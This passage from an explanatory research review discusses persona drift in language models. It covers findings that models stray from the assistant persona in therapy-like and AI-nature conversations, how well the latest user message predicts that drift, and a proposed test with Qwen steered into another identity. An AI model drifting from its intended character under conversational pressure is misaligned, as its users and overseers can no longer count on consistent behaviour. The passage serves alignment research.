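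Ordinary conversations also moved the models along this direction. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to this persona.

The meaning of the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² = 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. If so, a persona may last only while the user's messages encourage it, and beliefs that belong to the persona would be unlikely to last longer. But messages in a therapy conversation tend to resemble one another, so the latest message might predict the position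 only because it indicates the kind of conversation. The edited Aura conversation also suggests that earlier replies matter.

These experiments measured character, not factual belief. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, Gemma's answers reversed mainly on questions about the conversation's topic and hardly changed on general facts. A model's personas may therefore share general knowledge, while its answers about itself depend on which persona is active. To test this directly, researchers could steer Qwen until it calls itself Alex Carter and then ask what temperature to bake a cake at. If it still answered 350°F, that answer would not depend on the assistant persona.
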